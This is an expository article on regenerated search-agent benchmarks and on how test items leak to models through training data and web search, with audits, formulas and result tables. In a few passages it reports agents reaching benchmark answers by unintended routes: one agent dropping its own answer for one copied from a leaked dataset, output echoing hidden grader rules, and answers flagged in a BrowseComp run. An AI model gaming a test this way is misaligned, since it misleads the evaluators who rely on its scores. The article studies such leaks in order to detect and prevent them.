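# Dynamic benchmarks built from current topics and per-question web corpora

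## What these benchmarks are and what their scores are meant to show

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets people compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for systems that answer questions are fixed lists of questions, written and published once. For a newer group of benchmarks, aimed at systems that search the web, the designers instead publish a procedure for generating the questions. The procedure takes topics that are currently in the news or drawing public interest, runs a web search on each, has a language model write questions from the pages it finds, and discards questions that fail a set of checks. Running it again a few months later produces a different test about different events.

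The most fully documented example is *iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at the University of Washington and UC Berkeley released in March 2026. They start from a database of world news coverage and aim for questions that a reader can answer only by combining information from several web pages. A group at Columbia University built a similar benchmark, *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), a month earlier. They generate questions from recent news articles and promise a new release every quarter. Their first release had 340 test questions about events of November and December 2025, plus about 770 older ones for training and tuning models, and they put the total cost at roughly $700.

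### The parts of a benchmark and the systems it tests

A question-answering benchmark has four parts: a question, an answer key, the evidence that supports the key, and a scorer that compares a system's answer with the key. In iAgentBench, the question is a single sentence and the key is a name, a date or a short phrase. The evidence is the small set of web pages that a search returned for the topic, called the query-conditioned corpus. These pages are used to write and check the question. The system being tested has to find its own evidence, whereas many older benchmarks provide the evidence along with the question.

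*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where the answer must be identical to the answer key. Only 17.1% used a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the answer is right. Search benchmarks tend to use judge models because a correct answer about a news event can be worded in many ways. Both iAgentBench and LiveNewsBench use the grading procedure of SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions.

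These benchmarks use questions, although people also ask search systems for summaries, comparisons and advice. Dammu (2026), in *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild*, a doctoral dissertation by iAgentBench's first author, gives two reasons for using questions. They express a need for information compactly, and they don't prescribe how a system should work internally. The same question can therefore be given to very different systems, and three set-ups recur in this literature.

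The simplest set-up is a language model alone, without search or documents. Its accuracy is the closed-book score, which can come only from what the model learned in training or can reason out. The next is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program runs a search and gives the model the results before it answers. In the iAgentBench experiments, those results were the first page from SearXNG, an open-source search engine. The last is an agent, which works in repeated steps. At each step, the agent that Zhang and colleagues built can send queries and get back ten results for each, with titles and snippets, open a page from those results and read the full text, or stop and answer. It is limited to five searches and five page visits per question. Dammu and colleagues tested a different kind of repetition, called Reflexion, in which the model reviews the retrieved evidence and its own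 attempt before giving a final answer.

A score reflects the whole set-up, not just the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 82% on LiveNewsBench's 200 human-checked questions in the Columbia group's agent and 40% through Anthropic's own search service. GPT-5.2 scored 74% in the same agent and 90% through OpenAI's service. The comparison isn't clean, because Zhang and colleagues could not control how many searches the commercial services ran. Still, the gaps are large enough that a search score is hard to interpret without a description of the tools.

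### Static, topped-up, transformed and regenerated tests

A static benchmark has the same questions and answers every time it is used. SimpleQA is static, and so is HotpotQA, a 2018 collection of questions that each draw on more than one Wikipedia article. FreshQA also keeps the same questions, but its maintainers update the answers as the world changes.

Some test sets are topped up with new items. LiveBench adds questions from recent material such as the past year's mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench collects programming problems as contest sites publish them. Both mostly reuse problems that people wrote for other people to solve.

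A transformed test set changes the surface details of existing items but keeps their subject matter. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills the blanks with new values. *Encyclo-K* (2025) builds each question from several statements of knowledge, which its designers can swap for others to make a new question.

Regenerating the test set replaces all of its topics, pages, questions and answer keys. The construction policy stays the same. It consists of the rules for choosing topics, gathering pages and writing questions. An edition is the set of questions that a policy produces for one time window.

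Some benchmarks don't fit just one of these categories. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of hard search questions, has a planned yearly update with two steps. The first tests the strongest models of the day on the old questions without web access and deletes the questions that most of them get right. The second reruns the generating pipeline with a later date. The remaining old questions stay in, as in a topped-up test, while the new ones come from a policy. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search, describes the same scheme simply as regenerating the pool. *DailyReport* (2026) takes its topics from current trends, as iAgentBench does, but experts curate its 150 tasks, so each new edition needs their work again.

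There is a formal definition that covers all four kinds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, a survey, write a static benchmark as

$$\mathcal{D} = (\mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y}, \mathcal{S}(\cdot))$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of questions, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of expected answers and $\mathcal{S}$ the scoring function. A dynamic benchmark is a static one together with a transformation $T$ that acts on it over time:

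$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{dynamic}} = (\mathcal{D}, T(\cdot)), \qquad \mathcal{D}_t = T_t(\mathcal{D}), \quad t \in \{1, \ldots, N\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the test that systems take at time $t$, and $N$, the number of time points, may be infinite. The benchmark is static if $T$ changes nothing and topped up if $T$ adds items. For GSM-Symbolic, $T$ draws new values for the templates.

The survey's definition allows $\mathcal{D}$ to be empty, in which case $T$ creates the test from scratch. This is the case for iAgentBench and LiveNewsBench. They have no starting questions or answers, though the scorer can carry over, so $T_t$ has to draw all the content of an edition from the web as it stood in window $t$. Editions of a regenerated benchmark therefore differ because different things happened in the world, which nobody controls, whereas versions of a template benchmark differ because of a random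 draw that the designers control.

Starting with an empty $\mathcal{D}$ also makes some of the survey's own measures unusable. Chen and colleagues propose measuring a dynamic benchmark's scalability as the number of items it produces per unit of cost, and its collision rate as the overlap between two versions, both divided by the size of $\mathcal{D}$. When $\mathcal{D}$ is empty, both formulas divide by zero. A third measure, the difference between a new version and the original, can't be computed because there is no original. The criteria that still apply depend only on the editions themselves: whether the answer keys are correct, how much the difficulty varies between editions, and how much the editions differ from each other. This fits Dammu's view that the benchmark is the policy, and that any particular list of questions is only its output.

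### One event through the four steps

An invented event illustrates how these benchmarks are built. The government of a coastal country cuts its fuel subsidy, and diesel prices jump. A week later, dockworkers at the main port strike, and the port closes.

The build starts with a topic that ranks high on an attention signal, a public measure of what people or media are currently occupied with. For example, a port closed by a dock strike ranks high in a week when the news covers it heavily. The policy turns the topic into a seed query, a short string such as "dock strike port closure". iAgentBench gets its signal from GDELT, a project that tracks news coverage worldwide. LiveNewsBench uses Wikipedia's archive of current events.

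A program then sends the seed query to a search engine and keeps the pages it returns. Suppose there are eight. Three cover the budget and the subsidy, four cover the strike and the waiting ships, and one is an interview in which the union's leader blames the walkout on the price of diesel. These pages are the query-conditioned corpus for the topic. If the designers save this corpus with the question, it becomes a recorded slice, which lets later testers work from the same evidence after the live pages have changed or disappeared.

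A language model then writes a question from this material, such as "Which government decision led to the strike that closed the port?" The correct answer is "the cut to the fuel subsidy". In iAgentBench, the model works from a story graph, a condensed version of the pages in the form of a network of entities and claims. The answer is meant to depend on the link between the subsidy story and the strike story.

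The last step is to check the questions. iAgentBench gives each candidate question and its evidence to three judge models. A majority must accept the question, but a single objection is enough to reject it for certain faults, such as missing evidence or a second possible answer. The judges also apply a necessity test, which checks whether the question would still have an answer without the material about the subsidy. LiveNewsBench has the model that wrote the question answer it again from the articles, and drops the question if the two answers disagree. A person then reviews some of the remaining questions.

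Of the three set-ups, a model alone has to guess, because its training text ends before the strike. A model with retrieved pages gets one page of search results, which may or may not include the interview. An agent can read about the strike, notice that the union is complaining about diesel, and search again to find out why diesel went up.

### The claim behind a score

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 64.8% of a 500-question sample of iAgentBench correctly when it had the first page of search results to read. That score directly measures only performance on those 500 questions, but people who cite such a score usually want it to show how well the system finds and combines evidence on the web about topics people currently want to understand.

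Validity, a concept from educational and psychological testing, is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a test score. Shepard (2016) treats the definition in the US professional standards for testing as the consensus. That definition ties validity to the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests", so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning and recommends first specifying the inference to be drawn from a score, then the conditions under which each step of it holds. More theoretical inferences need more conditions. For example, concluding that an agent is good at making sense of the news requires far more than concluding that it got the port question right, which requires a correct key and a competent scorer.

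Benchmark designers have often offered no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found such evidence in only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers tend to naively read a score as performance on the task, and that the only validity conditions well known in the field are statistical: representative items, enough of them, and a test set independent of the systems being tested.

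Dammu and colleagues are more explicit than most. They list the characteristics they designed for: topics from real attention signals, pages that match what a search agent would read, questions that depend on several themes at once, questions that follow common user intentions, and regeneration over time to keep the evidence fresh and limit memorisation. Together with the reason for abandoning static tests in the first place, these amount to an argument with six premises:

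1. Public test sets leak. Their questions or answers reach the systems under test, through training text or through search results, so that a score partly reflects exposure.
2. Questions about recent events are not already known to the model. A high score therefore has to come from searching.
3. Attention signals pick out what people want to know.
4. The pages that the policy collects are the pages a person or agent searching on the topic would read.
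5. The questions need that evidence, and their answer keys are correct.
6. Editions can be compared, so that a higher score on a later edition means a better system.

Premise 2 is stronger than "the model has not seen this question". *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another test built on recent facts, describes agents that guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm the guess. Such an agent might suspect fuel prices as soon as it reads the word "strike". Premise 5 combines two requirements, since a question can depend on eight pages and still have the wrong answer key. On premise 6, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the wider field, describes dynamic benchmarks as changing the items while keeping results comparable "at the level of the benchmark objective". A regenerated test needs this comparability if people are to use it to track progress.

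The premises serve different purposes. Premise 1 is the motive for regenerating the test. If public test sets did not leak, a regenerated test could still measure well, but there would be much less reason to make one. Premises 2 and 5 support the claim that a score reflects finding and combining evidence, and premises 3 and 4 support the claim that it is informative about real use. A company choosing between two search agents this month, on one edition, can ignore premise 6, but someone charting progress over two years needs it to hold.

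The measurement theorist Michael Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. This applies to any use that needs several premises at once. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that evidence about AI systems usually comes from separate studies by different groups, whose conclusions may not fit together. For example, low closed-book scores on LiveNewsBench support premise 2 for that benchmark, but only iAgentBench's own scores can show whether the premise holds for iAgentBench, which chooses its topics and writes its questions differently.

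## How test questions reach the system being tested

Premise 1, that public test sets leak, covers two routes. In training-time contamination, the model's training text includes test questions or their answers. In search-time contamination, the system comes across them on a web page during the test. A model whose training ended before a test was published can't have memorised it, but with a search tool it can still open a page that reproduces the questions and answers.

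### One criterion for both routes

Dammu applies the same formal criterion to both routes. A test item is a pair $x = (q, a)$, a question and its reference answer. Each route has a source set, meaning the documents in which a leak could turn up:

$$S_{\text{pre}}(x) = D_M, \qquad S_{\text{ret}}(x) = R(q)$$

Here $D_M$ is the training text of model $M$, and $R(q)$ is the set of documents that a search for $q$ returns. The search uses only the question, because a system taking the test would not have the answer. Dammu flags an item on route $C$ if at least one document $d$ in the source set matches it closely enough:

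$$\exists\, d \in S_C(x) \ \text{ such that } \ f(\pi_v(x), d) \geq \tau$$

The function $f$ scores how similar two texts are, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The term $\pi_v(x)$ is the part of the item that the auditor looks for, which Dammu calls a view. The question-only view is $q$, and the question-plus-answer view is $q$ followed by $a$. A question-only match means that the question, or something worded very similarly, appears in the source. This may affect how a model responds, but it doesn't supply the answer. A question-plus-answer match does supply it, so it is more direct evidence that a system could look the answer up.

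### An audit of five question sets

Dammu ran this check on five public sets: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), WebQuestions (an older set of short factual questions), HotpotQA, SimpleQA and FreshQA. AI companies rarely disclose their training text, so Dammu used C4 as a proxy. Google researchers built this large public collection of web pages from an April 2019 crawl. For each question, Dammu compared the 1,000 C4 pages that best matched its keywords. For the search route, Dammu sent the question to SearXNG and pooled the first three pages of results.

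The similarity function was a set of five span detectors, each looking for a stretch of text that the item and the document share, such as eight or thirteen consecutive words, or 50 characters. A match from any detector was enough to flag an item. Looser measures based on meaning would catch more paraphrases, but a person can see what matched when the two texts share a span.

The table gives the percentage of questions with a match. The last column gives the average search-result position of pages that matched both the question and the answer.

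| Question set | C4, question only | C4, question and answer | Search, question only | Search, question and answer | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 3.9 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| HotpotQA | 9.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| WebQuestions | 7.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| SimpleQA | 11.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| FreshQA | 9.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

A low rate on one route doesn't imply a low rate on the other. SQuAD has the fewest matches in C4 and the most in search. Dammu attributes the search matches to SQuAD's questions staying close to the wording of particular Wikipedia passages, so a search leads straight to the passage. The dissertation's counts by website suggest a simpler cause, that the dataset itself is online. Of the matching pages for SQuAD, 967 were on the website where the benchmark's first author hosts the dataset, and 302 were on Wikipedia.

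The positions matter because a retrieval-augmented system reads only the top search results, such as the first page in the iAgentBench experiments. A page with both the question and the answer would often appear there. Pages that matched only the question ranked much lower, at an average position between 15 and 24.

### Leaked items, known facts and legitimate evidence

A close match between two texts doesn't prove that one came from the other. SimpleQA and FreshQA have the highest question-only rates in C4, but FreshQA came out in 2023 and SimpleQA in 2024. Unless Dammu searched a later version of C4, the matching pages are older than the tests, so they can't contain leaked test items. They must contain the same question or fact in similar words.

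Dammu describes all the rates as conservative lower bounds because the detectors miss paraphrases and C4 is only part of what models train on. That is reasonable for the amount of overlapping text. But the C4 figures for these two sets are far too high as estimates of leaked test items, because a 2019 crawl contains none of those items.

One of the dissertation's two worked examples has the same problem. It is the FreshQA question "What was the shortest war in history?", whose answer is the Anglo-Zanzibar War. Dammu counts this as training-time contamination because C4 includes the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* page on that war, but the page would exist even without FreshQA. The other example is a HotpotQA question about a stabbing at a 1969 rock concert. A search finds a research paper that quotes both the question and its answer, and that text is on the web only because of the benchmark.

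Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose separating the two cases by asking whether keeping the test set private would have prevented the exposure. It would have for the research paper but not for the encyclopaedia.

Three things therefore need separate names. A leaked test item is a copy of a benchmark question, usually with its answer, that exists because someone published the benchmark. A known fact is something the model learned from ordinary text, such as the encyclopaedia page. Legitimate evidence is an ordinary page that the system finds during the test and that supports the answer. The same page can supply a known fact to a system that read it in training and legitimate evidence to one that found it by searching.

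Known facts are still a problem for a search benchmark, because a model that already knows the answer doesn't have to search for it. For this reason, Angulo and colleagues count exposure to a question's source documents as a form of contamination, but only if it lets a system score without using the ability the test claims to measure. Keeping the test private doesn't prevent this exposure. Benchmarks usually address it by asking about recent events, though a model can sometimes answer even those questions from older knowledge. Legitimate evidence, by contrast, is material the system is supposed to find. If a question is based on three news articles about a strike, an agent that finds and reads those articles has done the task.

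In the dissertation's search results, the most common source of matching pages for HotpotQA and SimpleQA was Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, with 333 and 202 pages respectively. The sources listed for FreshQA were six Wikipedia pages and one page each from Britannica, Facebook, Reddit and a museum. Those for WebQuestions were mostly Wikipedia and Britannica. The audit therefore gives good evidence that search can reach leaked items from SQuAD, HotpotQA and SimpleQA, but very little evidence of this for FreshQA and WebQuestions.

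### Models that recite the test

Much stronger evidence of training-time contamination comes from models that write out the test themselves. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four Chinese base models in November 2026. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training to follow instructions. Evaluators usually show it a few solved examples and then a test question, and stop it once it has answered.

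Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rule so that the models kept writing. Any model would then produce more questions in the same format, but some produced the next questions in the actual test set, in order, with the correct answers. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if it appeared nowhere in the input and if the complete question, all its options or context, and the reference answer matched, ignoring capital letters and spacing. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model also had to reproduce the whole reference program. It is hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the test set. Two models also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the problems.

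The table shows the percentage of items that leaked in four of the 20 test sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA contains short-answer general-knowledge questions. The last two columns give each model's average score on all 20 sets, before and after Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | TriviaQA | Average | Average, leaked items wrong |
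|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.4 | <0.1 | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 | <0.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The rescoring moves ERNIE from first place to last and MiMo from second to third. The new averages don't measure the models' real ability, because a model gets no credit for a leaked problem even if it could have solved it unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to 3.7 for this reason. The adjustment also includes some false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of it. Qin and colleagues say this isn't evidence of exposure, but those items still lose credit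 in the averages. They account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lose, but ERNIE's loss of nearly 17 points is far too large for them to explain.

The evidence of leakage is weakest for the kind of question used in search benchmarks. TriviaQA is the closest of the 20 sets to a search benchmark, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. The high leak rates are for code, mathematics and multiple-choice science, and most of them come from one model. ERNIE recited 34.6% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the other three models recited none of it. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the item word for word, so a zero doesn't rule out leakage. But the study gives little reason to think that these models memorised large collections of factual questions.

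Leaks can also enter after the base stage. Terminal-Bench grades agents on computer tasks with tests that the agent can't see. Qin and colleagues found that on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that were only in the hidden tests. For its predecessor, Kimi K3, this happened on 1 of 63. In a task about harmonising a melody, K3.1 Pro's output included the four vocal ranges that the grader checks, although the instructions gave none. A judge model made these counts, so they are less certain than the word-for-word matches.

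ERNIE's recitations also show how much an audit of web pages can miss. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexed four collections of web text and other training data, 46 terabytes in all, and searched them for items from 24 benchmarks. It counted an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in a collection. HumanEval had no dirty items in three of the collections and one in the fourth, yet ERNIE can recite nearly all of the benchmark. HumanEval probably reached ERNIE by another path, such as a code repository or a dataset that someone added to the training mix.

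The same index can also overstate contamination. Its headline figure is that 40% of SQuAD is contaminated, but for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so they would be expected in a web crawl. The match rate in a crawl is therefore a poor measure of leakage, since it counts ordinary sources and misses leaks that arrive as data files.

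### Leaks that agents find while searching

The search route is easier to study, because a researcher can log the pages an agent opens. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. The rate was about 3.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, 2 to 4% for GPQA and about 1% for SimpleQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in a copy of the dataset, and gave that one instead.

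On Humanity's Last Exam, agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 percentage points for one agent and 20 for another. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by roughly 15%. If that means percentage points, the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam would fall by about half a point, because so few questions were contaminated. Han and colleagues point out that even small differences can decide which system leads on such a test.

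They also tried limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below those with normal search but stayed well above those with no search. The drop may come partly from losing copies of the test on sites other than Hugging Face and partly from losing newer, more useful ordinary pages, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

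Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the contents of pages rather than only their web addresses. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical and biological questions. A judge model counted a page as an answer leak only if the page contained long stretches of the exact question together with the correct answer. Under the judge's instructions, encyclopaedias, guidelines and research papers that merely help an agent work out the answer were legitimate sources.

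By this stricter standard, the agent found leaked answers for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams that exam-preparation sites copy widely, compared with about 8% for the medical part of MMLU and 3% for MedQA. A recent release date gives only limited protection, since two sets from 2025 also leaked, at 0.9% for MedXpertQA and 2% (only three of 149 questions) for a checked portion of Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues trace these newer leaks mainly to research papers, data-hosting sites and forums.

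On MedMCQA, the agent was right about 95% of the time when it had found a leaked answer, and 84% of the time when its results included a suspicious address but no page it read gave away the question or the answer. If it had answered the leaked questions at the lower rate, its overall score would have been about 2.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues give a higher figure, up to 4%, for the portion of Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions with no suspicious address in the results. With so few questions, a difference in difficulty could easily produce a gap that large, and on two of the six sets the agent was less accurate on the questions with suspicious addresses.

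A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so at most a few of those answers could have depended on the leak.

The hardest case in the study is PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no research questions based on summaries of medical papers in the PubMed database. Valyu, a commercial agent that can search PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but many on PubMedQA. Wang and colleagues report the rate as 78% in their main text but as 65 of 100 questions in an appendix. PubMedQA normally gives the model a summary with the conclusion removed, so an agent that finds the full summary also gets the missing conclusion. But the medical paper existed before the benchmark, and a good search agent should find the study that answers a medical question. Finding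 it therefore counts as a leak if the score is meant to measure reasoning from data, but not if it is meant to measure skill at searching.

### What blocking websites achieves

The obvious defence against leaks through search is to block the sites that host test sets. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes scores on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of hard search questions. They examined the logs of five agents and found leaks in 2.1 to 11.2% of the runs. They then blocked known hosts, filtered out queries and addresses that named the benchmark, and restricted the agents' access to local files. Overall accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Agents-A1, the agent with the most leaks, dropped from 63.4% to 58.3%, and its accuracy on the questions where leaks had occurred fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. The ranking of the five agents stayed the same, though Agents-A1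 fell below the 61.6% scored by Pang and colleagues' own model.

A blocklist only covers leaks that someone has already thought of. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved detector found 11 BrowseComp answers that the model, working as a team of agents, had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic added the sources to its blocklist, which had missed all 11, and reran the questions. Eight of the answers were still correct, so most apparently didn't depend on the leak, and the total score went from 86.81% to 86.57%. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build cheap tools for large workloads, also used a judge model to check the records of all 60 runs, since its blocklist might have gaps.

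Longer blocklists would exclude many sites that a search agent should use. Dammu found matching pages on Wikipedia for all five question sets, and found HotpotQA items in research papers. Blocking those sites would remove good evidence along with the leaks, and copies would still appear on forums and mirror sites.

Protecting the original file doesn't stop people from sharing the questions. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA both require users to request access on Hugging Face, but some users downloaded them and posted open copies. Some of these users also deleted the canary string, a unique marker that designers put in a file so that developers can find it and exclude it from training data.

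Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's designers can't certify for later users that it is free of search-time contamination. Whether a leak occurs depends on what a particular agent opened in a particular run, so whoever reports a score has to check that run's logs. Recorded slices let an auditor check the evidence behind a question, but they don't show what a live agent read.

### How soon a new edition leaks

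A regenerated edition begins with questions that are not in any model's training data or on any website. Once its designers publish it, it can leak like any other public test set. Han and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly questions can leak through search. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, and they ran their agents between mid-May and mid-June. Within about five months, agents could find open copies with answers, despite the access controls on the official version. This could happen much sooner, since an agent can reach a copy as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

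Training-time leaks should usually take longer, because a developer has to collect the text and then train and release a model. In a web crawl from January 2025, Xu and colleagues found matches for 0.9% of GPQA, which came out in late 2023. In the next crawl, they found matches for 2.0%. Matches fell from three of the 30 problems to one for the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 5.5% to 0.8% for GSM8K. Each crawl evidently picks up different pages, so these figures don't give a steady rate of leakage. They also don't cover data files that a developer adds directly.

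LiveNewsBench's quarterly schedule would replace an edition before five months had passed. That helps only if people stop using the old edition, and anyone who tests a new model on last year's takes on both risks. None of these studies followed a regenerated edition after its release, so its lifetime is unknown. How designers publish an edition probably affects its lifetime. Dammu and colleagues release each iAgentBench question with its answer, the retrieved pages, the story graph and the judges' verdicts. This lets outsiders check the answer key, but it also puts each question next to its answer on the public web.

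## Whether a recent question is new to the model

Even when a question hasn't leaked, a model may know the answer or be able to guess it. Premise 2 assumes that this doesn't happen with questions about recent events. Benchmark designers usually take pages published after a model's knowledge cut-off and assume that the answers are new to the model too.

### Recent pages, events, facts and answers

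A recent page can be entirely about the past. In November 2025 a fact-checking site examined the claim that Ronald Reagan signed a 1986 law requiring emergency rooms to treat anyone who needs care. Every current model's training data probably includes text about that law.

A page about a recent event can still lead to a question about an old fact. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates multiple-choice questions from the previous day's news. One question from February 2025, when Pope Francis was in hospital with a respiratory infection, asks in which year he had part of a lung removed. The operation took place in 1957.

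A recent fact can also be easy to predict. One LiveNewsBench question asks which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock that was allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Many models answered "the CIA" without searching, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agency's long history of covert operations abroad.

An answer is unpredictable if neither older knowledge nor the wording of the question narrows it down much. For example, another OKBench question asks who in Cambridge's psychiatry department called for new dementia treatments on a particular day. A model without search would have to guess from the whole department. Even this question is easier as multiple choice, because two of the three wrong options are a Fox News medical analyst and a Fox News health writer.

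Predictability is a matter of degree. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure it for whole texts. They collect newly published text and calculate how many bits a model would need to encode it:

$$B_\theta(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token (a word or part of a word) after reading the ones before it. Better predictions mean that the text takes fewer bits to encode. With predictions from the model Gemma 4 31B, news collected for July 2026 can be encoded at 7.5% of its original size. Much of that saving comes from grammar and stock phrases, but the result shows that new text can still be largely predictable. The same measure would work for answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in four, encoding that answer takes two bits.

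Tan and colleagues also explain why a recently published test may not be new to the model. The model may have been trained on a copy or paraphrase of the same content. The recorded publication date or the model's cut-off may also be incomplete.

### Fact-checks written from memory

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, estimated how many newly published claims a model could check without new information. They studied automated fact-checking, in which a system searches for evidence about a claim and decides whether that evidence supports it, refutes it or leaves it unsettled. They compared 901 English claims that professional fact-checkers had covered between October and December 2025 with 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a static set whose newest claim dates from October 2020.

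They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. GPT-4o-mini then broke each of these articles, and the human fact-checker's article on the same claim, into short statements of evidence. The contamination score measures how well the two lists match:

$$s = \frac{1}{n} \max_{P} \sum_{(g,h) \in P} f(g, h)$$

Here $n$ is the number of statements in the human list, and $f$ is the similarity of two statements. $P$ pairs statements $g$ from the model's list with statements $h$ from the human list, using each statement at most once. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. If a human article has four statements, and the best pairing gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

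He et al. calculated the score with three versions of $f$. One is METEOR, which compares wording, and they kept AVeriTeC's threshold of 0.25 for it. The other two use embedding models, which turn each statement into a list of numbers so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. To set a threshold for these, two people with expertise in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 of the claims as contaminated or not, and agreed on 97.8% of them. A threshold of about 0.6 matched their final labels best, with 75.6% agreement for one embedding model and 82.2% for the other.

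A claim counted as potentially contaminated for a model only if it passed all three thresholds. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims passed, depending on the model. He and colleagues then had each model check the claims with web search. The table compares each model's results, in percent, on the claims flagged for that model and on the rest. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each of the three verdicts and averages the scores equally, so a system can't do well just by choosing the most common verdict.

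| Model | Stated cut-off | Claims flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, rest | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Aug 2025 | 17.1 | 61.0 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Oct 2023 | 23.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 20.1 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None given | 20.3 | 57.9 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
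| Qwen3.5-122B | None given | 29.3 | 74.6 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 47.2 |

Every model did better on its flagged claims. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap in Macro-F1, at 11.34 points. The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant.

He and colleagues examined four claims that all six models could match. Three concern old facts. For example, a claim from December 2025 says that an English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. The fourth says that Barron Trump announced a run for the Senate in 2028. No model could have read about this claim, but a model can work out that he would be too young from his birth year, 2006, and the rule that senators must be at least 30. Being too young doesn't stop someone from announcing a run, so the model is still partly guessing.

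### Whether the score detects memory or guessing

The matching score doesn't separate memory from a good guess. With this score, He and colleagues flagged more claims for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o-mini's cut-off is almost two years earlier. If the score mainly reflected knowledge of recent events, the older model should have had fewer flagged claims. The flagged claims must depend largely on older facts that both models know, or on details that any fact-check of such a claim would probably mention.

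The embedding scores show the same pattern, averaging 62 to 67% on the AVeriTeC claims, which are from 2020 or earlier, and 53 to 60% on the new ones. A text on the right subject evidently scores quite high even if the model doesn't know the particular facts. Embedding models also often give similar vectors to statements that contradict each other, so a wrong guess can count as a match.

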